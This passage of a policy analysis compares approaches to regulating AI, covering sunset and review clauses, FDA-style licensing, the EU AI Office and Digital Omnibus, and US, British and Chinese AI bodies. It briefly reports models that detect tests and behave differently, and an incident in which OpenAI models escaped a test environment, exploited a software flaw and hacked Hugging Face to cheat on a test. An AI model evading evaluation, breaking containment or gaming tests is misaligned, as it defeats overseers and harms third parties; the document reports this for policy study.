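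Congress has often renewed expiring powers with little change. The Patriot Act of 2001 put an expiry date on 16 surveillance powers so that legislators would look at them again, and in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. The FCC's auction power, however, lapsed because of a dispute about military radar.

Congress has to renew the FDA's fees every five years, which is a good example of a deadline that leads it to revise the law. If Congress missed the deadline, the agency would lose much of the money that pays its reviewers. Industry, the FDA and both parties all want a bill, so Congress can add other changes to it. The 2012 renewal, for instance, included the repair to the De Novo route. A sunset clause probably works best when letting it lapse would hurt the people who have to agree on renewal, but wouldn't cause chaos.

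Review clauses on their own are weaker. Since 1980, American agencies have had to review rules that weigh heavily on small businesses within ten years of issuing them. In 2007, Congress's auditors examined nine agencies and found that they had carried out more than 1,300 reviews of all kinds since 2001. Reviews required by law mostly ended with no change, while those that officials chose to do led to action more often. This may be because officials pick rules they already suspect are wrong.

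The EU's 1985 law on liability for defective products required the Commission to report every five years. The Commission wrote the reports, but legislators amended the law only once, in 1999, and did not replace it with one that clearly covers software until 2024.

Another remedy is to let an agency update a number in the law, as the EU's AI Act does for its computing threshold. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, has had this kind of power since it was founded. In 1971 it adopted exposure limits for several hundred chemicals, most of them from a 1968 list. In 1989 it tried to tighten 212 limits and add 164 new ones in a single rule. A federal appeals court overturned the whole rule in 1992 because OSHA had not justified each limit separately, and most of the 1971 limits still apply. The 2024 APHIS ruling likewise overturned an agency's update and left older rules in force.

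Automatic adjustment avoids this problem. Companies must notify the US government of mergers above a certain size, and a 2000 law ties that threshold to national output. The threshold rose from $50 million to $126.4 million by 2025 without anyone having to argue for each increase. A threshold based on computing power is harder to index, because the amount a developer needs to reach a given ability falls each year and nobody has a reliable yearly measure of the risk.

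### An FDA for AI

If old laws fit badly and are hard to update, one answer is a new agency with powers designed for the purpose. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed one to a Senate committee in May 2023, to license the most capable AI models. Andrew Tutt, a lawyer, had already proposed a new agency in *An FDA for Algorithms* in 2017.

Supporters usually have the FDA's rules for new drugs in mind. A company tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals, then asks permission to test it on people, usually in three phases that run from a few dozen volunteers to several thousand patients. The company cannot sell the drug until the FDA has reviewed the results and approved it. In *Safe before sale* (2023), Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, recommended a similar structure for large AI models. The developer would have to demonstrate safety, and the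 regulator would itself examine the evidence at several points in a model's life.

The attraction is that the burden of proof shifts to the developer and the regulator gains the power to get information. Data protection authorities had neither advantage with ChatGPT until after its release.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell found several weak points in the analogy between drugs and AI models. Unlike a pill, a model keeps changing after approval, a problem the FDA already has with software. Drug reviewers know roughly which harms to look for, but for advanced AI it is uncertain what those harms are. A bad drug injures the people who take it, whereas a model's harms can spread to people who never used it. Carpenter and Ezell did not reject approval altogether, but thought regulators would first need better tests and some experience with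 milder rules.

Congress built up the FDA's powers over drugs in stages, so a proposal that copies the finished system skips several decades of learning. It also matters which of the FDA's processes is copied. Most medical software reaches the market by comparison with an older product, and an understaffed AI licensing body that used this process might start approving each model because it resembled the last one. Approval before sale does nothing about a dangerous model that its developer uses internally first.

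Dickinson's worry about incumbents has some force here because a licence costs a small firm proportionately more than a large one. Proposals that cover only the few most capable models partly address it. The firms present at the start will also ask for rules that suit them, as the early broadcasters did with the radio commission.

### Attempts to compare regulators systematically

Writers on AI usually choose a precedent because they know it or like it. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, tried to choose more fairly by scoring all the US federal agencies they could find data on. They used five measures:

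- how many words in the agency's rules impose a restriction
- what share of its staff hold a doctorate
- how heavily it has fined the largest companies
- how often its rules mention risk assessment
- how often its rules mention assessing uncertainty

The EPA ranked first. On a scale where the top agency scores 1, the Federal Reserve was second with 0.54, and the average was 0.03. The FDA and the FCC were both in the top 5%.

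The researchers presented the list as a way to find cases to study, not as a ranking of good regulators. That caution is justified, because an agency can score well by having a long rulebook, and none of the five measures shows how fast it corrects a mistake. The FCC ranks near the top after two decades of reversing its position on broadband. OSHA's unchanged chemical limits would count in its favour on the first measure as much as updated ones would.

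Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, graded six cases of AI oversight on a four-grade scale from strong to failing. The criteria were legitimacy, accountability, the ability to correct or halt a system, people's power to contest decisions, whether authority sits at the right level, and resilience. American courts' use of software to predict reoffending was graded strained on legitimacy, accountability and people's power to contest decisions, and adequate on the rest. The FDA's regime for AI devices did better, with a strong grade for accountability because the agency collects evidence, holds public hearings and can order a product off the market.

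Across the six, legitimacy and contestability came under strain most consistently, while correction and resilience depended more on how well people had designed the institution. Rost also found that the obstacle to oversight changes as systems become more capable. The sentencing software is opaque because its maker keeps it secret, and a court could order disclosure. Recent frontier models can detect a test and behave differently during it, so access to the documents, or even to the model itself, may not be enough. Biotechnology did not prepare regulators for this, because products such as salmon do not change their behavior when inspected.

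Rost graded every case himself and offered his patterns as hypotheses. He pointed out that the cases with the most capable AI may also be the ones with the weakest institutions, so six examples can't show which of the two causes the strain. Separating the two would require a regulator with strong legal powers over frontier models and some years of practice. His cases with the most capable AI included only Britain's testing institute and the companies' voluntary commitments.

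## The EU AI Office and the product-safety law it came from

The EU AI Office, a department of the European Commission, has strong legal powers over the most capable AI models but only four months of practice using them. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models (models that can do many different tasks), test the models, and fine the companies. The AI Act, the law it enforces, follows a pattern that European governments developed for products such as machines and toys.

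### How Europe regulates a product

Until the 1980s the European Community tried to replace national product rules with detailed common ones, one product at a time, and some of these laws took more than a decade to agree. Meanwhile a company whose gas heater met French rules might not be able to sell it in Germany. In 1985 governments adopted a simpler method, which they wanted as much for trade as for safety. The EU updated it in 2008, and it works like this:

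1. A law sets broad requirements for a type of product. A machine's moving parts, for example, must not injure the person operating it.
2. European standards bodies, whose members come mostly from industry, turn the requirements into technical standards. Authorities presume that a maker who follows the standards has met the requirements.
3. The maker decides what the product is for, which the law calls its intended purpose. It tests the product for that purpose, writes up the evidence and attaches the CE mark. For some riskier products, an outside body has to check the work.
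4. National market surveillance authorities check goods already on sale, and can order a maker to repair, withdraw or recall them.

Under EU product-safety law, officials don't approve most products before sale, so the system is quick and cheap to run. It suits a kettle well because the maker knows what a kettle is for, the kettle stays the same after sale, and an inspector can buy one in a shop and test whether it overheats.

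### From uses to models

In April 2021 the Commission proposed applying this system to AI. The proposal sorted AI by use, and the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, still describes four levels of risk. The Act bans a few practices, such as scoring people's social behaviour. Most of the duties apply to high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications or marking exams. For some other systems, the only duty is to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and the rest have no new duties. The proposal therefore regulated AI systems with a purpose, so a language model inside a spam filter would face almost no requirements, while the same model inside a tool that ranks job applicants would face dozens.

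Sorting AI systems by use made sense for the AI that companies were selling at the time, but a model that can write poems and rank job applicants has no single use. Officials in the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, had noticed the problem by late 2021, and ChatGPT's release a year later made it urgent. In June 2023 the European Parliament asked for rules for the models themselves. In November, France, Germany and Italy resisted such rules, preferring codes of conduct, and negotiators reached a compromise in December.

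The compromise was a case of layering. Lawmakers left the rules on uses in place and added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, with duties that apply whatever the model is used for. Every developer of such a model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

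A model falls into that second group if it has "high-impact capabilities". Those are hard to measure, so lawmakers added a threshold based on training computation. The Commission presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to the text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will exceed the threshold, but may argue that the model is not dangerous.

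The Commission set up the AI Office in early 2024 and gave it sole charge of the new chapter. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, counts this as an advantage over data protection, where splitting enforcement among national authorities has slowed cases.

Because the new chapter was short and formal standards would have taken too long, the Act called for a code of practice to fill in the details. Independent experts led the drafting, which had more than a thousand participants, and the Commission published the code in July 2025. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that 24 developers had signed by the summer of 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but not Meta. Signing is voluntary, but developers must show that they meet their duties, either by following the code or in some other way.

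The code requires signatories to assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It lets companies choose the tests and safeguards they consider appropriate. Methods can therefore improve without rewriting the code, but it is harder for officials to prove that a company has fallen short.

### The powers that took effect in August 2026

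The duties on developers had applied since August 2025, but for a year the AI Office could not enforce them. Its powers now form a sequence:

1. **Documents.** The office can require a developer to hand over technical documentation, test results and other information.
2. **Evaluation.** If the documents aren't enough, or if the office's panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, the office can test the model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can demand access through the developer's normal interface or by other technical means, including source code.
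3. **Corrective measures.** It can tell a developer to comply, reduce a risk, restrict the model, or withdraw or recall it. A developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.
4. **Fines.** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €50 million, 3% would be only €1.5 million, so its ceiling is €15 million. Christoph puts Alphabet's at more than €9 billion.

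The powers cover any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and refusing to give information is an offence (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The panel has 60 experts, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, will advise the office on testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office also opened complaint channels for the public, for companies that build on others' models, and for whistleblowers. Only the whistleblower channel accepts anonymous reports, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

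### An incident the EU read about

The office's first hard case came before it could use these powers. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, including its flagship Sol, had broken out of a test environment. They had used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet and then hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They were trying to cheat on the test they were taking, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

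Brando Benifei, the Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, said that Europe's response had been "silence", according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

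The complaint is fair, though the office was only partly to blame. Developers of the most capable models already had to report serious incidents, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for failing to do so. It is also unclear whether this incident counted. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property or the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in at a software company fits that list poorly. The code of practice fits better, because it asks signatories, including OpenAI, to report serious cybersecurity breaches within days.

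On August 24, three weeks after its powers began, the office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose AI models. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests showed the office expected companies to have already checked whether their models counted as systemic risks, drafted their documents, and either signed the code or found another way to comply. Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about testing and incidents. Mätzler's firm represents such developers in the EU, so he has seen the process from their side.

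Christoph had argued in May that early requests to all signatories would set a routine, whereas waiting for a scandal would teach companies that the office only reacts. By that standard, the office began well. But it titled the letters "Simple request for information", a phrase that elsewhere in the AI Act means a request a company may decline, though any answer must be accurate. If the phrase means the same here, the office started with its mildest tool.

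### Thirty-six people

The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, Stan reported. According to the Commission, the whole office had 125 people in late 2025, against a target of 140, and many of them work on research funding and other matters far from enforcement. Gardhouse and colleagues compare this with METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, which has about 30 employees and works almost entirely on the risks from models acting as agents. The experts who led the drafting of the code wanted 100 people in the office's safety unit alone.

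The office struggles to hire technical staff partly because of pay. Its senior technical posts pay roughly $52,000 to $109,000 a year, compared with $200,000 to $340,000 at METR. EU officials pay no national income tax on their salaries, which narrows the gap, but it is still large. The office must also follow the Commission's ordinary hiring rules, which are slow and have to balance nationalities. Those rules are better suited to recruiting lawyers and economists for life than to hiring technical experts who have competing offers from AI companies and want a quick answer.

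The Commission was adding staff as enforcement began, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). The office can also draw on its scientific panel and outside evaluators. Thirty-six people may well be enough to read what about two dozen developers submit and to test a few models thoroughly. They could not do that and also investigate several companies at once, each with its own team of lawyers.

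### Intended purpose and AI agents

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a company's email. The rules for high-risk uses start from the maker's statement of what a product is for, but an agent's maker may not know how it will be used. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of a legal agent that a company buys to read leases. If the company gets into a lawsuit and the agent starts weighing evidence for it, the agent may have moved into a high-risk category without anyone changing the software. Even ordinary systems are hard to classify, and in a 2023 study they cite, experts could not settle the classification of nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

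Even when an agent counts as high-risk, the requirements fit it badly. The Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, but an agent that allocates scarce public housing has to balance need against waiting time and local policy, so there may be no correct answer to compare its choice with. The Act also requires something like a stop button that brings the system to a safe state, which helps little if the agent has already sent a payment. The companies that supply an agent's tools often have no duties under the Act, because they make neither the model nor the system.

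In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines under which a general-purpose system would count as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A bare disclaimer would not be enough if such uses were clearly foreseeable. The FDA does the opposite, leaving a chatbot outside device law mainly because its maker doesn't call it a medical product. The Commission is stretching a concept from product-safety law to cover a new product, and a court may have to decide whether the law allows that.

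Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that the whole framework suits agents badly. This is convincing for the rules on uses but less so for the chapter on models. In 2023, lawmakers avoided the worst problems of the older concept of intended purpose by leaving it out of that chapter, so developers' duties there don't depend on it. Under the code, signatories should also test a model as part of an agent, with tools and over long tasks.

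### A law that starts with a sale

The Act also keeps product law's starting point, which is when a maker puts something on the market. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before then. That timing works for a kettle, which can't burn a customer if it never leaves the factory, but an AI model can do harm over the internet without ever leaving its developer, as OpenAI's models did from inside a test environment.

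Some obligations apply before a model is released. A developer must notify the Commission during training if it expects a model to cross the threshold, and the code asks signatories to assess risks during development. But a company could keep its strongest model for its own engineers, and the Act's preamble treats purely internal use as outside the market in most cases. The leading companies increasingly use unreleased models for their own research, so this gap probably matters more than the trouble with agents.

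### A threshold that ages in two directions

When negotiators chose the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations in December 2023, only GPT-4 and perhaps one or two other models were thought to exceed it. By mid-2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30. The threshold was meant to cover only the few most advanced models, but it now includes many that are well behind the best.

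It also misses some capable ones. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. Three years contain four and a half such periods, so a developer could match a model that took 10^25 operations in late 2023 with about

10^25 ÷ 2^4.5 ≈ 4 × 10^23

operations in late 2026, roughly a twenty-third as many. This had begun to happen by January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which came close to the best American models on many tests of reasoning. Epoch AI put the training of its base model at around 3 × 10^24 operations, well below the line.

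The training-compute threshold is still useful as a first filter, because a developer knows the figure before the model is finished and can't easily dispute it. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, but each designation requires a reasoned decision, which a 36-person unit can't make very often. Gardhouse and colleagues add a more basic objection, that an agent's risk depends heavily on the tools and permissions it gets, which no measure of training can capture.

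### Late standards and late authorities

The product-safety system depends on technical standards and on a national authority in each member state, and the AI Office controls neither. The Commission asked the European standards bodies to finish the standards by April 2025, but in mid-2026 they expected to need until the end of the year. Governments had until August 2, 2025, to name their authorities, but by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which body would be their single point of contact, according to 高.

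A company that wants to assess its own product has little to assess it against if there are no standards, and nobody checks the result if there are no authorities. The parts of the Act that lawmakers copied from product law depended on both, and they fell behind. The chapter on models relied instead on a code of practice and one central office, and it took effect on schedule.

### What officials can change without a new law

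The drafters expected some of the Act to become outdated, so they let the Commission update certain parts by delegated act. The Commission writes these rules itself, and they take effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either extends the period.

| Feature | What it takes to change |
|---|---|
| The 10^25 threshold and related benchmarks | Delegated act |
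| Whether one particular model counts as a systemic risk | Commission decision |
| High-risk uses within the eight areas the Act lists | Delegated act |
| The code of practice | New drafting by experts and companies, then the Commission's assessment |
| The eight areas themselves and the list of banned practices | New law |
| The definition of a general-purpose AI model and the link to the market | New law |
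| Fines, start dates, and who enforces what | New law |

The Commission's power to write delegated acts runs for five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects, so legislators can't let it lapse through inattention, as Congress did with the FCC's power to hold auctions. The Act also requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology, but the Commission decides when that is. Raising the threshold would free some companies from their duties and lowering it would impose duties on others, so either change will have opponents.

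The Act also has review clauses, which require the Commission to consider each year whether to change the list of banned practices, report by August 2028 on whether the AI Office has enough powers, and review the whole Act by August 2029, including whether Europe needs a separate AI agency. Elsewhere, reviews required by law have mostly ended without change, but these at least cover the questions most likely to need an answer.

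### The Digital Omnibus

Lawmakers revised the Act before any of the longer reviews was due. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI alongside its plan to change data protection law. Negotiators failed to reach an expected agreement in April 2026 because they disagreed about how the Act should treat products that already had their own safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Parliament approved the negotiated text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). It took effect on July 27, six days before the main high-risk rules were due to start.

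| Kind of change | What the Omnibus did |
|---|---|
| Delayed | Rules for high-risk uses, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027; for AI built into regulated products, from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 |
| Added | Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent or child sexual abuse material, from December 2, 2026 |
| Loosened | Companies must support their staff's understanding of AI and no longer have to ensure it; machinery moves out of most of the Act and into its own law |
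| Centralised | The AI Office alone supervises many AI systems as well as models |

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) gives the AI Office sole charge of systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model, and of AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. OpenAI's ChatGPT therefore comes under the AI Office, while a travel company's assistant built on the same OpenAI model comes under a national authority. National authorities also keep charge of AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing, border control, banking and the courts. For the systems it supervises, the office can enter and seal business premises, make a company's promises binding, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company complies. It can also recover its costs from companies that break the rules. The law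 provides for "adequate resources" for the office but doesn't set a figure.

### Adaptation or retreat

People who see the Omnibus as healthy revision can point to its speed. It went from proposal to law in eight months and came within two years of the Act itself, whereas the American rules on engineered crops went sixteen years without a successful revision. The official reason for the change, that standards and authorities were not ready, was true. Lawmakers also responded to a new harm by banning sexual deepfakes. In January 2026, manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material made with the chatbot Grok appeared on X. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) notes that the Commission had to open its investigation under a different law, the Digital Services Act. The AI Act's own ban was in force before the year ended. *Digital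 Omnibus on AI* (2026), an independent guide to the changes, stresses that lawmakers rolled back nothing that already applied. That is nearly right, but they did weaken the duty to train staff, which was already in force.

This was arguably a retreat. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman ruled that out the next day, but four months later the Commission proposed delaying the same rules by up to 16 months. The companies got much of what they wanted, and governments that had failed to name their authorities on time got later deadlines. The AI Office has none of the protection from political direction that the EU treaties give data protection authorities, because it is a department of the Commission, which also handles the EU's trade relations and industrial policy.

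The delay also gives companies 16 more months to put high-risk systems on the market before the rules begin. Systems already on the market when they begin are exempt until their makers significantly change the design. The Omnibus made clear that if a company has sold even one unit by then, it can go on selling others of the same type without meeting the requirements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but other buyers could be using exempt ones for much longer. Congress made a similar exception for medical devices in 1976, and the FDA was still dealing with the results forty years later. The European version is milder, because a new product can't qualify by resembling an old one. But it discourages makers from improving old systems, since a significant change would bring the full set of duties into force.

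On balance, the Omnibus looks like a reasonable fix for the parts of the Act that were late, but it also made concessions that the delays did not require. For instance, moving machinery out of most of the Act had little to do with missing standards. The Omnibus kept the date of the rules for the most dangerous models and strengthened their enforcer. That is some evidence against a general retreat, though those rules apply to a couple of dozen developers, most of them American or Chinese, while the high-risk rules would have applied to thousands of European firms with voters and lobbyists at home.

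The Commission had wanted the new start date to depend on when the standards were ready, but lawmakers chose fixed dates. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, lawmakers will have to pass another law to delay the rules again or let them take effect without the standards companies were supposed to follow.

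## AI bodies in the United States, Britain and China

The EU AI Office can fine a developer partly because its parent, the European Commission, already had experience enforcing law against companies. By contrast, the United States put its AI body in a measurement agency, Britain put its own in a ministry that promotes the technology industry, and China gave the job to its regulator of online content. Two years before the first Western institutes opened, Stix (2021), in *Foundations for the Future*, predicted that early choices about such bodies would either constrain or speed up later governance, partly because governments surprised by events tend to use the institutions they already have.

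### The United States: testing inside a standards agency

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was founded in 1901. It maintains the country's official time, publishes encryption standards and helps industries agree on how to measure their products. It does not license or fine companies, and its influence comes from others choosing to adopt its methods.

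After President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023, the Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute within NIST. NIST said the institute would advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced AI. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their models before and after release. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and in June his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026, after Trump adopted "super intelligence" as his term for AI, it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

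No law creates the centre. It works under NIST's general powers and the Secretary's directions, so a Secretary can rename it or change its tasks without asking Congress. The statement accompanying the 2026 spending law gave the centre "up to" $10 million, according to Federal Budget IQ. If each employee cost $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, that would support 40 people and leave nothing for computing. IFP, a think tank that wants a larger centre, puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican who has sponsored a bill to write the centre into law, thinks it needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

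The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. The administration hired and fired one director within days in April 2026, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*).

In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the new administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Companies often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the model can do without them. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some of the work is classified.

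There is much less published work. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), released in July, covers a Chinese model that anyone can download. It judged the model roughly equal overall to an American one released six months earlier, and in cyber skills to one released four months earlier. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. Two former officials said in November that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). Critics fear officials could soften or hold back findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre attention and money.

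The centre still publishes some work on methods, as one would expect of a standards agency. Under its new name it has issued guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, and NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. Publishing results on particular companies' products is more awkward, because the centre needs those companies' consent.

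### Decisions made around the centre

The more consequential American decisions of 2026 went to other officials. On June 2 Trump signed an order that lets developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. A rejected draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a summary by the lobbying firm BGR, several agencies were to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities to determine which ones the order covers, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would have the final say. The signed order also routed NIST's advice through the Commerce Secretary, whereas the draft had gone to NIST's director for it.

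The White House accord followed on September 29. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised internal controls, outside audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The same day, the vice president praised the policy of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*).

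The promises had no dates until the task force met the companies in early December. By December 31, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

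Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from stricter rules about who may do the work, but the question is fair. In 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board to inspect financial auditors. AI auditors have no equivalent. The NIST centre could at least define what an adequate audit covers, but the administration hasn't said how it will check that companies keep their promises.

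Meanwhile the administration has tried to limit what states can do. The December 2025 order that told the FCC to consider a disclosure standard for AI also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that make developers alter "truthful outputs". The FTC polices unfair competition and misleading business practices under the Federal Trade Commission Act of 1914, to which Congress added the ban on deception in 1938.

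On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted two to zero to seek comment on a statement about when federal rules override state AI laws. Under the proposal, federal rules would automatically override a state law such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict, Broadband Breakfast reported. For example, a state might require the maker of a hiring tool to correct scores that come out lower for one group of applicants. On the FTC's theory, if the original scores were accurate, the corrected ones mislead the employers who rely on them. The state would then be requiring what federal law forbids, so its law would be overridden. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the FTC has no authority to override state law.

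The theory looks weak. Under the FTC's 1983 test, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. A company that tells employers it has adjusted the scores misleads nobody, so it can obey both laws. A policy statement also doesn't bind courts, and since *Loper Bright* judges need not defer to the agency's reading of the law. But the statement may still lead a state that expects a lawsuit to write a milder law. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 act with a narrower law based on notices, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department.

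A statute would settle much of this. The FRONTIER Act, a bill from Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply their general laws, regulate the businesses that use AI, protect children and set terms for their own purchases. In November Trahan called instead for a federal "floor" that states could exceed. If federal law gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and a state allowed only 24, the original text would override the state rule, while her version would keep it. Democrats take control of the House in January, and the bill's sponsors are already rewriting it toward a floor.

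Two other texts would give the centre the legal basis it lacks. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), would do so in the first part of a wider law on frontier AI. A June version of a separate bill (House Science Committee, 2026) would also let the Secretary study whether to move the centre elsewhere in the department or make it an agency of its own. The drafters were evidently unsure that the centre belonged in a standards agency.

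### Britain: a start-up inside a ministry

The British government announced a £100 million taskforce on AI models in April 2023 and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as its chair in June. The taskforce was meant to work more like a start-up than a civil service department, and it recruited researchers from AI companies and universities. It became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which is also responsible for attracting AI investment.

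On February 14, 2025, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It would also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The same day, the government signed a partnership with Anthropic.

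The new name changed the institute's remit less than critics feared. Weapons and cyberattacks had been central from the start, and the institute kept its work on models escaping human control. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Most of the work it dropped was on fairness and social effects. A minister could order the change in a press release because the institute, like its American counterpart, has no founding statute.

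It also has no legal right to see a model, which limited its access early on. At Bletchley, leading companies had agreed that governments should test models before release, but five months later Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given the institute anything close to such access. Access then improved, and the British and American institutes jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024.

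In a typical test, the company provides access to a nearly finished model, sometimes with safeguards removed. The institute's staff give it hacking challenges and questions in biology and chemistry, and try to break the safeguards on the version that the public will use. They send the results to the company, which decides what to change and when to release the model, and the institute cannot delay the launch.

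Even so, the work of Britain's AI Security Institute has been useful. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that the best models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from less than a tenth in late 2023. The institute's testers broke the safeguards of every system they tried, though the effort needed had risen sharply for some. Other governments and companies now use Inspect, the institute's free software for running evaluations. Inspect may stay in use even if the institute's remit changes, because each test built in it gives other users more reason to choose it.

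In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful AI models, and the government repeated the plan in the King's Speech that July. That November, Kyle said the planned law would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. By the end of 2025 the government had not published a bill, and ministers were talking more about letting companies test AI products under relaxed rules and leaving most AI to the regulators of each industry.

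### China: a registry for recommendation systems

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) controls what appears on the Chinese internet. It shares its offices and staff with a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. When officials began to worry about the power of feeds such as those on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, the CAC treated the feeds as a content issue.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. A company whose service can shape public opinion or mobilise people must file the algorithm's name, type and uses within ten working days of launch, along with an assessment of its own system. The CAC checks the filing and publishes a short summary in a public registry. The first list, in August 2022, had 30 algorithms.

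The registry was easy to extend because its drafters had defined "algorithmic recommendation" to include technology that generates or synthesises content, as well as ranking and search. Rules on deepfakes brought more companies into the registry from January 2023, and measures on generative AI followed that August. Regulators layered these rules on a definition that already fitted, much as the concept of personal data had suited the Italian order against ChatGPT.

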